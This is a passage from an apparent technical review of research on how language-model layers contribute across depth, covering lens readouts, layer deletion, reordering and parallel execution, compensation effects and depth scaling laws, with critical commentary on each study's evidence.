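The last result has a simple alternative explanation. If the lens shows "the" at layer 5 for most passages, it will be right early, by coincidence, whenever the next word is "the". Gupta and colleagues also recorded when the final token entered the top ranks and stayed there, and found a similar ordering, so coincidence is unlikely to explain the whole result.

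For the fixed-option tasks, they also ran a patching experiment, which doesn't use a lens. They copied the state at the last token of a sentiment question into the same layer while the model was answering an exam question. After a patch in an early layer, the model still answered A, B, C or D. After a patch in a late layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". The last token's state therefore becomes tied to one task's answers partway through the model. But the experiment doesn't show that the model chooses from a list it has already assembled, because the model could select the format and the answer by separate routes that meet near the end.

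### Are the early guesses in the model or in the lens?

The common-word guesses depend on the lens used. With the logit lens, Gupta and colleagues found mostly rare tokens in the early layers. They attribute this to the logit lens's known failures in those layers, which is reasonable, but it means the only evidence for the guesses comes from the tuned lens.

A result from Anthropic's Claude models casts doubt on that evidence. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared several lenses in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In about the first third of the layers, the tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens only because of the constant b, which is the same for every passage and so carries no information about the text. If the same is true of the four models Gupta and colleagues studied, the early preference for common words could come from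 the lens's training rather than from the models themselves.

Gupta and colleagues checked for bias in two ways. They retrained the lens with the influence of "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common prediction in early layers. They also found that the average probability the lens gave each token matched the model's final average. This second check is inconclusive, because a lens that ignored the text and always returned the average prediction would pass it. The replacement rate is more informative. About a fifth of Pythia's early common-token predictions remained unchanged at the final layer, although "the" makes up only 4 to 5 percent of the text. That suggests the early readouts vary at least somewhat with the passage.

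The choice of lens also affects when an answer seems to appear. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the tuned lens showed a model starting to complete a pattern six layers earlier than the logit lens did. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite the top-ranked word and that information the model uses may never rank near the top.

### Input early, output late

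Changing the state at different depths avoids having to choose a lens. In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) asked three models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, questions such as what month comes four months after January. In one intervention, they shifted the state at the word "January" towards the average state for another month. In the other, they shifted the state at the last word of the prompt towards the average last-word state for prompts with a different answer.

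Changes to the input word had a larger effect than changes tied to the answer in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and a smaller effect in the last third. The pattern was the same for changes to the number of months instead of the starting month, and for similar questions about days and hours.

Some of this follows from the set-up, because every prompt ends with the same word, "is". Until the model copies the month and the number to that position, the state there is almost identical in every prompt, and the shift that Haim and McNamee calculate from it will be close to zero. Once the model has copied the information, changing the original word comes too late to affect the answer. The switch may only mark the point where information moves from one position to the other, which is consistent with all three accounts.

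The result counts against the strongest version of refinement, in which the last position has a rough answer from the first layers and every later layer improves it. In these tasks, the last position seems to have little of an answer until well past the middle of the model.

### Drafts and intermediate results

Suppose a lens shows "the", then "London", then "New" at successive layers as a model completes a sentence about the Statue of Liberty. These are estimates of the same answer at different points in the computation. They don't show that the model considered London and then ruled it out, or that reaching "New" depended on "London".

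Gurnee and colleagues found a quite different pattern in one example, where they gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. They read the model's states with a new method, the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small nudge to a state would change what the model goes on to write, on average over many texts. The lens's top result was first 21, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. The numbers 21 and 42 are correct answers to earlier parts of the problem, rather than poor guesses at 49.

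The tuned lens can hide such steps. On a question that required the model to identify Mars before giving its colour, the Jacobian lens showed "Mars" and then "red", while the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside assessment that Anthropic invited, explains that the tuned lens is trained to predict where a state usually leads, so it picks up results that later layers have yet to compute. The tuned lens could therefore make a model that worked in stages look as if it had a draft of the answer early on and only grew more confident in it.

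Later layers should partly correct a change to a draft, but not a change to an intermediate result. In the example of four blocks approaching 8, changing the value after the second block from 6 to 2 changes the final value from 7.5 to 6.5, so a difference of 4 shrinks to 1. In the sum, replacing 21 with 30 should change the answer from 49 to 67, so a difference of 9 grows to 18. The later steps don't correct this change because they have no other source for the number.

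Gurnee and colleagues found by patching that each number affected the answer at the same depths where the lens had shown it. The review's attempt to repeat the arithmetic results on a smaller model, Qwen 3.6 27B, failed, possibly because of a set-up error or because the model was less capable. *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2* reports that the Jacobian lens failed all 11 tests on GPT-2, a much older model. The lens seemed to do well at one point, but only because it returned commas and spaces, which are common enough to score well whatever the model is computing.

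## Skipping, reordering and parallelising language-model layers

Researchers have also deleted layers from language models, as Veit and colleagues did with image classifiers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* describes what its authors believed to be the first such test on a transformer. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other barely changed the model's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 6 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

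### Deleting or swapping one layer

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, then tested the altered models on a million tokens of ordinary text. Except when the change was at either end of the stack, they kept 72 to 95 percent of the originals' prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. Deleting or swapping the first layer made the models assign very low probability to every word. Swapping the last two layers had the same effect on Pythia but not on GPT-2.

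Swapping two layers in the middle of the model did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that the order of some operations doesn't matter. But both layers still contribute after a swap, so swapping could do less harm than deleting even if order mattered a good deal.

They propose that language models work in four stages:

- **Detokenization.** The first layers join word fragments into words and names. Attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens, draws mostly on the nearest tokens here.
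- **Feature engineering.** The next layers work out properties of the text, such as its sentiment. Probes for such properties become more accurate, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the next word.
- **Prediction ensembling.** From about halfway, neurons that raise the probability of particular words become common, and the lens readings move towards the final prediction.
- **Residual sharpening.** In the last layers, neurons that lower the probability of particular words outnumber those that raise it.

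The evidence for ensembling in the third stage is thin. Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict from neuron activity whether the next token would end in "ing", and probes using several neurons did better than probes using one. But almost any probe should do better with more information, whether or not the neurons make independent errors.

The stages resemble the functional groups that Liu and colleagues describe. But the evidence for the stages is averaged over many tokens, and Lad and colleagues acknowledge that this may hide what happens to particular kinds of token. A model could pass through all four stages without computing the intermediate conclusions that a reasoning trail lists.

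### Rearranging the middle layers

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) made much larger changes. They compare the layers to painters on an assembly line, each adding a few strokes to a shared canvas. Their main model was Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They left its first and last layers in place and changed how the middle ones ran, without retraining. The table lists the changes from most to least harmful, by median score across several benchmarks.

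| Change to the middle layers | What each middle layer can build on |
| --- | --- |
| Replace them all with copies of the centre layer | The output of earlier copies of the same layer |
| Skip them | Nothing, since none of them run |
| Run them in parallel and average the results | Only what the early layers wrote |
| Run them in reverse order | Results from layers that normally come later |
| Run them in random order | On average, half of the layers that normally come before it |
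| Run them in parallel and average, three times over | Every middle layer's output from the previous round |

Repeating the centre layer was worse than removing all the middle layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers do different jobs, which counts against the idea that they all make the same correction. However, they also found that repetition pushed the state away from the values that later layers normally receive. Jastrzębski and colleagues had to scale down a repeated block in an image network for a similar reason. Some of the damage may therefore come from how much the repeated layer adds to the state.

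Random layer order performed better than reverse order. If the layers worked independently, the two orders should perform about equally well. A random order leaves about half of all pairs of layers in their original order and a full reversal leaves none, so the result suggests that some layers use the output of earlier ones.

Averaging makes the parallel runs harder to interpret. Suppose ten layers each write a vector of length 1 in the same direction. In sequence they add 10 to the state, but their average adds only 1, and three rounds of averaging add 3. Repetition therefore restores some of the lost size, and it also lets the layers respond to one another. Sun and colleagues favour the second effect as the reason repetition helps. In their analogy, layers are painters, and one who specialises in wheels may need to see the body of a car first. They found that the best number of rounds grew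 roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers, but we would also expect this if repetition helped by restoring the lost size.

The damage also depended on the task. Scores fell fastest on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, and ARC, a set of science questions. They fell more slowly on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, and WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. Running layers in parallel caused a gradual decline on every benchmark except GSM8K.

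One GSM8K problem asks for the total cost of three sets of clothes. With a few middle layers run in parallel, the model still set up the right multiplications but got the arithmetic wrong, giving 50.50 for 16.50 × 3 and 142 for 42 × 3. The unaltered model correctly gave 49.50 and 126. This is a single example, so the pattern may not hold for other problems.

Not every model is equally tolerant. Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama 2, while Pythia-6.9B was more fragile, especially when the order changed.

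### Ignoring the neighbour's write

Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, also ran layers in parallel, but added their writes instead of averaging them. In the notation used earlier for a pair of layers, the normal result and the parallel one are

y = h + g1(h) + g2(h + g1(h))

ŷ = h + g1(h) + g2(h)

The second layer now receives the state from before the first layer's update. The error, y − ŷ, equals Kim and Lim's dependence d, so the experiment shows the effect on a model of forcing d to zero for chosen layers.

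Each layer has two parts, attention (A) and a feed-forward part (F), which processes each token's state separately. Written out in full, the approximation is

ŷ = h + A1(h) + F1(h + A1(h)) + A2(h) + F2(h + A2(h))

The two parts of a layer still run one after the other, but nothing passes from the first layer to the second.

The unaltered Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 6.2. Running layers 17 to 27 in parallel raised it to 9.3 and cut the number of sequential layers from 32 to 23. Shuffling layers 15 to 25 raised it to 9.1. Calvo González and colleagues reduced the depth most by running consecutive pairs of layers in parallel from layer 4 to layer 29, which left 19 sequential layers and gave a perplexity of 9.1. Running layers in groups of three worked less well.

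They describe the harm from the pairs as minor, but perplexity rises by 47 percent, from 6.2 to 9.1. The typical probability the model gives the correct next token falls from about 16 to 11 percent. Over a passage of 20 tokens, the correct text becomes about 2,150 times less likely.

The result for pairs is also less radical than it may seem from the number 19. Each pair still receives the output of all earlier pairs, so the altered stretch contains 13 sequential steps. Most layers can evidently work without the output of the layer just before them, but they may still need output from further back.

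For their benchmark tests, Calvo González and colleagues used a faster version that departs slightly from the equation: both feed-forward parts read the combined output of the two attention parts. These are the accuracies for Llama 2 7B, in percent:

| Sequential layers | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | PIQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 (unaltered) | 45.8 | 52.0 | 78.2 | 80.1 |
| 25 | 45.3 | 49.5 | 76.7 | 78.5 |
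| 24 | 40.8 | 48.4 | 75.8 | 78.5 |
| 23 | 35.2 | 44.9 | 73.7 | 78.3 |

MMLU is a four-choice exam covering many subjects, so guessing gives 25 percent. Reducing the number of sequential layers from 25 to 23 roughly halved the model's margin over guessing, but hardly changed its score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. The MMLU score began to fall when the parallel stretch reached back to layer 12, which suggests that answering MMLU questions requires some layers before the middle of the model to run in order.

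In Llama 3.2 3B, running layers 13 to 25 in parallel pairs lowered the MMLU score from 56.1 to 46.9 percent. Retraining only those layers raised it to 53.0 percent, and further training did not help.

### Knowledge tests and mathematics

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed runs of consecutive layers. For each run length, they chose the run whose input and output were most alike, which was usually deep in the model. They then "healed" the model with a little further training.

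MMLU scores stayed nearly flat until 45 to 55 percent of the layers were removed in Llama 2 models, 35 percent in Mistral 7B and about 20 percent in Qwen models. Then the scores dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. On GSM8K and HellaSwag, the largest Llama 2 model got worse as soon as any layers were removed.

Gromov and colleagues suggest that the shallow layers are important for storing knowledge and the deeper ones for more complicated computation such as reasoning. They also considered another explanation, that removing layers hurts tasks with long answers because small errors can accumulate. But when they had the model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, its score again stayed flat over a wide range of layers removed.

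Tasks don't divide neatly into knowledge and reasoning. Gromov and colleagues count HellaSwag as a test of common-sense reasoning, while Sun and colleagues count it as a "semantic" task. Scores on it fell as soon as layers were removed but held up fairly well when layers were reordered. Answering its questions may require particular layers to be present, but not in a particular order.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, found a similar gap in newer models. They removed a quarter of the layers and retrained the models on answers written by the unpruned versions. Llama 3.1 8B kept about 90 percent of its performance on multiple-choice and similar tests, but only 63 percent on tasks that required writing solutions, code or summaries.

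They then retrained pruned models specifically on GSM8K problems. Llama's score rose from 0.9 to 51.5 percent, compared with 79.3 percent before pruning, and Qwen 2.5 7B's rose from 2.1 to 65.2 percent, compared with 89.4. Mistral 7B reached only 11.3 percent, compared with 46.1. Even much longer retraining may not restore the lost performance. Minitron, which had half its layers removed and was then trained on about 94 billion more tokens, scored 23.9 percent on GSM8K after Shrestha and colleagues had tuned it, roughly half the score of the model they compared it with.

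Removing even one layer could sharply reduce performance in maths or coding, but it mostly had little effect on summarising news articles. To separate arithmetic from the difficulty of writing a long solution, Shrestha and colleagues asked for the answers to short sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of each reply. Removing certain middle layers from Llama still caused large drops in accuracy. Removing layer 23 from Qwen made unmatched parentheses much more common in its code.

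These results are the clearest signs that some layers do work that others cannot replace, but they don't show that the work is sequential. If one layer did all of a model's addition, deleting it would ruin arithmetic even if that layer read only the input. The reordering experiments are better evidence of sequential work, because maths suffers even though every layer still runs. The next section covers whether harder problems make more use of the later layers.

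### When later layers compensate

A model can work nearly as well without a layer even when other layers depend on it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found a case of this in *The Hydra Effect*. They tested a language model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a baseball player played. In each test they replaced the output of one layer's attention part with its output for other prompts, then measured how much every later part of the model pushed towards the original answer.

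After one attention layer was switched off, a later one often raised the answer's score more than before, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. Some later feed-forward layers that normally lower the leading answer's score also lowered it less. When the switched-off layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together offset about 70 percent of the effect of removing it. The model was trained without dropout, which switches parts off at random, so it had not learned to compensate that way.

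Suppose a layer contributes 2 points to an answer's score. If later layers compensate for 70 percent of that contribution, deleting the layer lowers the score by only 0.6. The later layers supply the other 1.4 points by changing what they write when the first layer's write is missing, so d = −1.4. The deletion therefore has a small effect partly because the later layers depend on the deleted one. This dependence isn't a sign of composition, though, because the later layers are making up a shortfall, not building something new.

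Ahmad and colleagues, who found counterweights active in undamaged models, dispute that these components are backups that activate only after a failure. Most of the components they tracked responded linearly to signal strength, and lines fitted to three strengths predicted the response at other strengths fairly well. A backup would instead do nothing until the signal fell below some level and then switch on.

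Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found that counterweights of one known type explain only part of the repair. They used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In the largest GPT-2 model, they disabled ten attention heads (units within the attention parts) that retrieve the name. The rest of the model recovered 0.97 points of the lost score. Weaker suppression from heads that normally oppose the predicted name contributed 0.32 points, and changes in all the other components contributed 0.51. Some of those other components could be counterweights that the test for suppression heads missed.

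Compensation also shrank as models got larger. After damage worth 0.5 points, the Pythia model with 410 million weights recovered completely, while the one with 12 billion recovered only about 0.12 points. Lad and colleagues found that deeper models cope better with missing layers, as did Gromov and colleagues. If the pattern in this one task holds more widely, compensation can't be the main reason deeper models cope better.

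Layers correct one another in undamaged models too. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers write in seven families of language models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Mistral, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the model tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. Doubling what one layer wrote made the next layer oppose it more strongly, so the next layer was responding to the one before it.

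The later layer reverses the earlier write selectively, cancelling some directions almost entirely and strengthening others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, without having tested it directly, that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones. For the last three digits of 1,808,202, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer, using the earlier digits, might keep only "million".

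When two such layers run in parallel, the second cannot correct the first. Some of the extra perplexity that Calvo González and colleagues measured could therefore come from missing corrections rather than missing intermediate results. Numbers are among the most corrected tokens, which might also help explain why arithmetic is so fragile.

Models don't always recover when a layer is skipped, repeated or swapped. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) tested these changes in transformers that make predictions from tables of data. Performance usually dropped and then recovered over the following layers, but in one model, TabPFN 2.5, the damage from changing early layers typically lasted through the final layer.

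### Rare failures and accumulated losses

Average perplexity can barely change when a model loses an entire skill. Suppose one token in a hundred is the result of a calculation, and a lesion cuts the probability of the correct result from 90 percent to 1 percent. If nothing else changes, perplexity rises only from 6.2 to about 6.5. Accuracy can also be misleading. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues cite earlier work in which compressed models kept similar scores while some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

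Different questions may also depend on different layers. For each question, Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, searched for a separate route through the model that could skip some layers and repeat others. For more than 75 percent of the questions the original models answered correctly, they found a shorter route that also gave the right answer.

The search used the correct answers to decide which routes to keep, so it could succeed by luck. On a four-choice question, ten independent random guesses include the right answer 94 percent of the time. On ARC's easier questions, the search reached 95.8 percent for all six models, even though their original scores ranged from 25 to 76 percent. Because the search reached the same score however good the original model was, its success looks more like the result of repeated guessing than of finding which layers each question needs.

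Losses from single deletions also compound. If each deletion preserved 95 percent of a model's predictions and the effects were independent, ten deletions would preserve about 60 percent. If each preserved 72 percent, ten would preserve less than 4 percent.

In practice, the losses from deleting different layers need not be independent. If two layers can each supply the same fact, the model keeps the fact when either one is deleted but loses it when both are. Gromov and colleagues found that MMLU scores stayed flat as they deleted more layers, then collapsed. This pattern fits such redundancy better than a steady accumulation of small losses. Testing layers one at a time would not have predicted the collapse.

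## What language models gain from extra layers

Many language models keep working after losing a layer, yet deeper models generally perform better. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared 132 language models and found that depth predicted benchmark scores even after they controlled for width. They then asked whether deeper models carry out longer chains of steps, each building on the one before, or do a shallower model's work in smaller steps.

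They mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and repeated the main tests on other Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. Most of the results are based on just 10 problems from GSM8K.

### How much each layer changes the state

The simplest test compares the length of the vector each layer adds with the length of the state it receives. In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio is fairly steady through the first half of the model, drops sharply around the middle and rises again only in the last few layers. Through most of the first half, the added vectors point partly against the existing state, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as erasing information. From around the middle onward, they point partly along it, strengthening what is already there. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that a layer that erased one feature and added a new one would appear only to erase.

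Some of the drop is arithmetic. Llama rescales the state to a standard size before each layer reads it, a design called pre-layer normalization, or Pre-LN. At the start of training, writes have about the same length at every depth, while their running sum keeps growing. If every write has length 1 and is perpendicular to the earlier ones, the sum has length 2 after 4 layers and length 8 after 64. The fifth write is then half as long as the state it is added to, and the sixty-fifth is an eighth as long. Training could compensate by enlarging the later layers' weights, but most training recipes penalise large weights.

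The rescaling also makes one layer depend less on another. Removing a write of length 1 from a state of length 8 changes the next layer's rescaled input by only about an eighth.

In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) attribute the small contribution of deep layers, which they call the curse of depth, to this growth. If states and weights are random and independent, as their theory assumes, the state's variance (roughly its squared size) grows at least in proportion to depth and at most exponentially. In the exponential case, very deep layers pass their input on almost unchanged. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that, among trained models of the same width, deeper ones had higher variance at the last layer, as expected.

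Sun, Song and colleagues also trained two models with 130 million weights that differed only in where the rescaling happens. In the Pre-LN model, removing almost any layer after the first did little harm. In the other model, which rescaled the sum after each write, the early layers were dispensable but the deep ones mattered. So stacking many layers does not inevitably make the deep ones weak.

Their remedy divides each layer's rescaled input by the square root of the layer's number, which slows the growth of the sum. It lowered the loss of models with 130 million to 7 billion weights. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found no sign in its three diagnostics that the remedy makes models use their later layers more, so it may improve models for some other reason. Models that gained their layers gradually during training did score higher on depth use.

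### What depends on a skipped layer

In their second test, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer and compared the write of every later layer l with its normal write:

change = ‖w_l − w̄_l‖ / ‖w_l‖

Here w_l is the normal write, w̄_l is the write with the earlier layer missing, and the double bars mean length. For the layer directly after the skipped one, the top of the fraction is the length of Kim and Lim's dependence d. A value of 0 means layer l writes the same thing with or without the earlier layer, and a value of 1 means the change is as large as the write itself.

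Skipping a layer in the first half changed later layers' writes considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. Yet the second-half layers mattered about as much as the others for the model's predictions. This pattern fits ensemble averaging better than refinement, which is how Csordás and colleagues describe these layers. A refining layer corrects whatever error remains, so its write should change when an earlier correction is missing, but the second-half layers hardly affect one another.

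In a variant of the test, Csordás and colleagues checked whether later tokens use what a layer computed. They skipped a layer only for tokens up to a random point in the text, then measured the effect only on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half of the network made almost no difference, except for a few at the very top. They conclude that these layers do not compute results that later tokens reuse.

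Some decline is inevitable because information passes between tokens only through attention, and attention in each layer reads what earlier layers wrote. Later tokens therefore can't read what the last layer writes, and only the last layer can read what the second-to-last layer writes. But this would produce a gradual decline, not a sharp drop halfway up the model.

Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest change across all tokens and problems, so that a layer needed only occasionally would still show up. But if a late layer were needed in one problem out of a hundred, a sample of ten random problems would miss it about 90 percent of the time. The test shows that late layers don't usually build on one another, but it doesn't establish how often they do in unusual problems.

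Some layers clearly do build on others. In another version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues removed what one layer had added from the input of a single later layer, without letting the change spread further. They found scattered pairs in which the later layer depended strongly and directly on the earlier one, and the two layers were not always close together. That fits the earlier finding that most neighbouring layers can run in parallel.

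Qwen 3 32B was an exception to the usual pattern. Its early layers hardly used one another's results from earlier tokens. The model began to combine information across tokens only around layer 40, and a single layer gathered most of it. An important step that depends on many earlier results therefore happens in the second half of this model.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solves a problem in steps, a longer problem should involve later layers. Csordás and colleagues summarised where a model does its work in a depth score:

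depth score = Σ l·e_l / Σ e_l

Here e_l is the effect that skipping layer l has on later tokens. For four layers, effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give a score of 2, while effects of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a score of 3.

The score did not rise with problem difficulty in MATH, a collection of competition problems, or with the number of hops (remembered facts) needed to answer a question in MQuAKE. The comparison used 20 problems at each MATH difficulty level and 20 MQuAKE questions at each number of hops.

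They also replaced one token's state at a time with an uninformative average in individual problems. In an arithmetic problem, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the model and then stopped mattering together. If the model had computed the steps in order, the numbers for the last step should have mattered until a later layer than the numbers for the first. The result for a two-hop question was less clear.

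The depth score counts only effects on later tokens, so it would miss a late layer that finishes a calculation for the word the model is about to produce. A hard problem with a long written solution also doesn't necessarily make any single word harder to predict, since the model can read earlier results from the text. And a flat score means little if the model can't answer the longer questions. The result is good evidence that harder problems do not lead models to reuse more late-layer results, but weaker evidence about how many steps a model can take before producing one word.

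Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended these tests to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. They defined effective depth as the layer where a model switches from building its answer to refining it, and located the switch in three ways:

- the layer where writes begin to point along the existing state instead of against it;
- the layer where the logit lens's distance from the final prediction falls below half its maximum;
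- the layer where the lens's five most likely tokens first overlap with the final five by more than 30 percent.

These are the results on GSM8K for models without extra training in following instructions or writing long reasoning:

| Model | Layers | Direction of writes | Lens distance | Lens overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 16 | 22 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 11 | 23 | 24 |
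| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 30 | 40 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 46 | 57 | 59 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models of different sizes use roughly the same share of their layers. The share also stayed about the same across three tasks of increasing difficulty, from HellaSwag to competition mathematics. It was no higher in models trained to write long reasoning before answering, so their better results probably come from the written steps rather than from more computation per token.

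The measurements are too inconsistent to give a precise share of layers before the switch. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the switch comes at layer 11 by one measure and layer 24 by another. In a version of the smallest model trained to write long reasoning, the switch measured by lens distance comes at layer 1 on GSM8K but at layer 24 on the competition problems. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the two lens measures are unstable. Even if the share is constant across model sizes, the larger model could still be doing far more sequential work, because by the direction of writes the 64-layer model has 46 layers before the switch and the smallest has 16.

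Training may explain part of the pattern. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on only arithmetic, later steps of a calculation did use later layers. The effect was clearer in models that were not trained to predict the questions, and clearest in a design that reuses the same weights at every layer. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model on the same arithmetic had only a marginal effect. They judged these effects by eye from a few examples, but the results suggest that transformers can learn to use depth this way even if ordinary training on text doesn't lead them to.

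### Matching a small model to a large one

Csordás and colleagues also compared the states of two Qwen 2.5 models, one with 28 layers and 1.5 billion weights and the other with 48 layers and 14 billion weights. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's state from the smaller model's. Training all 1,344 maps took 80 days on one graphics processor.

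Csordás and colleagues found that layers at the same relative depth in the smaller and larger models matched best, so the middle of the small model corresponded to the middle of the large one. They conclude that the larger model stretches the same computation over more layers. If the larger model first did everything the smaller one does and then added new steps, layer 14 of one should match layer 14 of the other, and the last 20 layers of the larger model should be hard to predict from the smaller one.

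The two ends of the models would match in any case, since both models start from the same tokens and predict over the same vocabulary. The match in the middle is more informative, but the method could miss small additions. Suppose the maps have a typical error of 50 percent, and the larger model adds an intermediate result that makes up 1 percent of the state's squared length. If the maps failed to predict that result, the error would rise only to 51 percent. The comparison also covers only one pair of models.

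### How loss falls with depth

Liu and colleagues approached the question through the loss, which for a language model is the logarithm of its perplexity. They separated the effects of width and depth with the formula

loss = a/m^α + b/L^β + c/D^γ + E

where m is the width of the state, L is the number of layers, D is the number of training tokens and E is the loss that remains because text is partly unpredictable. They fitted the formula to 203 data points from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained in 2022 to study how loss depends on size and data. The depth exponent β came out at 1.2 ± 0.3, or 1.1 ± 0.2 when they did not count the first and last layers.

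Ensemble averaging predicts an exponent of 1. Suppose each of L layers tries to make the whole change that the network needs and contributes 1/L of the result, with an independent error of about 1/L. Independent errors partly cancel, and their squares add up:

L × (1/L)² = 1/L

With 4 layers the typical squared error is 4 × (1/4)², or 0.25, and with 16 layers it is 0.0625. Near the best possible prediction, the extra loss is proportional to the squared error, because the loss is flat at its minimum. The part of the loss that depends on depth therefore falls as 1/L, where L is the number of layers. If all the errors pointed the same way, they would not cancel, and extra layers would not help.

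For refinement along a smooth curve, each layer covers 1/L of the route. Over that short stretch the correct direction changes by about 1/L, so a fully trained layer misses its target by about 1/L × 1/L = 1/L². If these errors are independent, their squares add up to

L × (1/L²)² = 1/L³

Going from 12 to 48 layers would divide the depth term by 4 under averaging and by 64 under smooth refinement. The fitted exponent gives a factor of about 5 (3.5 to 8 within one standard error). The exponent for smooth refinement, 3, is six standard errors from the fit.

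Liu and colleagues checked the reasoning by training small networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer network. When all the layers of the larger network had the same weights, so that its state followed a smooth curve, the exponent rose to about 3 after full training. When each layer had its own random weights, the exponent stayed near 1. But the smooth case also gave about 1 early in training, so a language model that refines its state smoothly might do so too if it is undertrained. A second argument against smooth refinement is that, in real language models, the updates written by neighbouring layers point in nearly unrelated directions.

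Width and depth are also hard to separate in the Chinchilla models, because the wider ones are usually deeper too. Depth grows roughly as width to the power 0.67, so the fitted depth term falls about as width to the power −0.8, not far from the width term's exponent of −0.98. Resampling the data gave a depth exponent of 1.01 ± 0.02, a much narrower range than the main estimate and centred on a different value. Both estimates are far from 3, but the exponent is probably less certain than the narrower range implies.

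An exponent of 1 is also consistent with composition. Suppose the share of words that need more than L consecutive steps is proportional to 1/L. A network with L layers that worked purely by composition would fail on just those words, so its loss would also fall as 1/L.

To test for composition, Liu and colleagues measured how far each layer turns the state, looking for easy tokens whose states stop changing early. In Pythia-410m, the states of 99.6 percent of tokens kept turning by similar amounts throughout the middle layers. The states of the other 0.4 percent stopped changing early, and those they checked belonged to the first tokens of documents. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turned the state less, roughly in inverse proportion to depth.

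The angles measure how much the state changes, not what the change contains. A layer that does not help predict the next word may still write information that later tokens will need, so similar angles across layers do not show that each layer is doing the same job.

### Averaging within stages

Liu and colleagues concede that their results allow for a weaker form of composition, in which layers form the functional groups described earlier, with averaging inside each group. In that case, adding layers would enlarge the groups without adding steps.

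The exponent does not indicate whether the layers form one group or several. If L layers form three equal groups whose errors add up, each group has L/3 layers and a squared error proportional to 3/L, so the total is proportional to 9/L. Doubling the number of layers still halves the loss from depth, even though the network works in three consecutive stages.

Liu and colleagues found two such groups in Pythia-12b with a patching experiment. They gave the model a sentence placing the Space Needle in downtown Seattle, cut off just before the city's name. They corrupted the landmark's name so the model could no longer answer, then restored one state at a time. Two clusters of states restored the answer, an earlier one at the landmark's name and a later one at the word "downtown". In their interpretation, the earlier layers retrieve facts about the landmark and the later ones extract the city.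 Within each cluster, the effect fluctuated from layer to layer, which they take as a sign that the knowledge is spread over several layers whose computations are noisy and redundant.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) offer more evidence of a distinct middle stage in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*. They gave models sequences that follow the same pattern in different words, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained a probe to recognise patterns in one vocabulary and tested it on the other. The probe worked best on the writes of the middle layers, where the individual words were harder to identify. These layers apparently turn information about words into information about patterns.

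A probe alone cannot show that the model uses those patterns. Zhang and colleagues also ranked the attention heads in Gemma 3 12B by how strongly they seem to combine information, then removed different groups of them. Reasoning accuracy fell more when they removed the heads that combine the most information than when they removed random heads, and it fell least when they removed the heads that mainly preserve information. The experiment shows which heads matter for reasoning, but not that they work in a particular order.

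### When a low effective depth is misleading

Gahtan and colleagues define effective depth by the similarity of a model's states:

effective depth = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L)·r_k)

Here r_k is the average similarity between states k layers apart, and the sum runs from k = 1 to L − 1. With two layers, the formula reduces to 2/(1 + r_1). Suppose the first state contains only write A, and the second contains A plus an unrelated write B of the same size. Because both states contain A, their similarity is 0.5. The effective depth is then 1.33, even though the two layers do different work.

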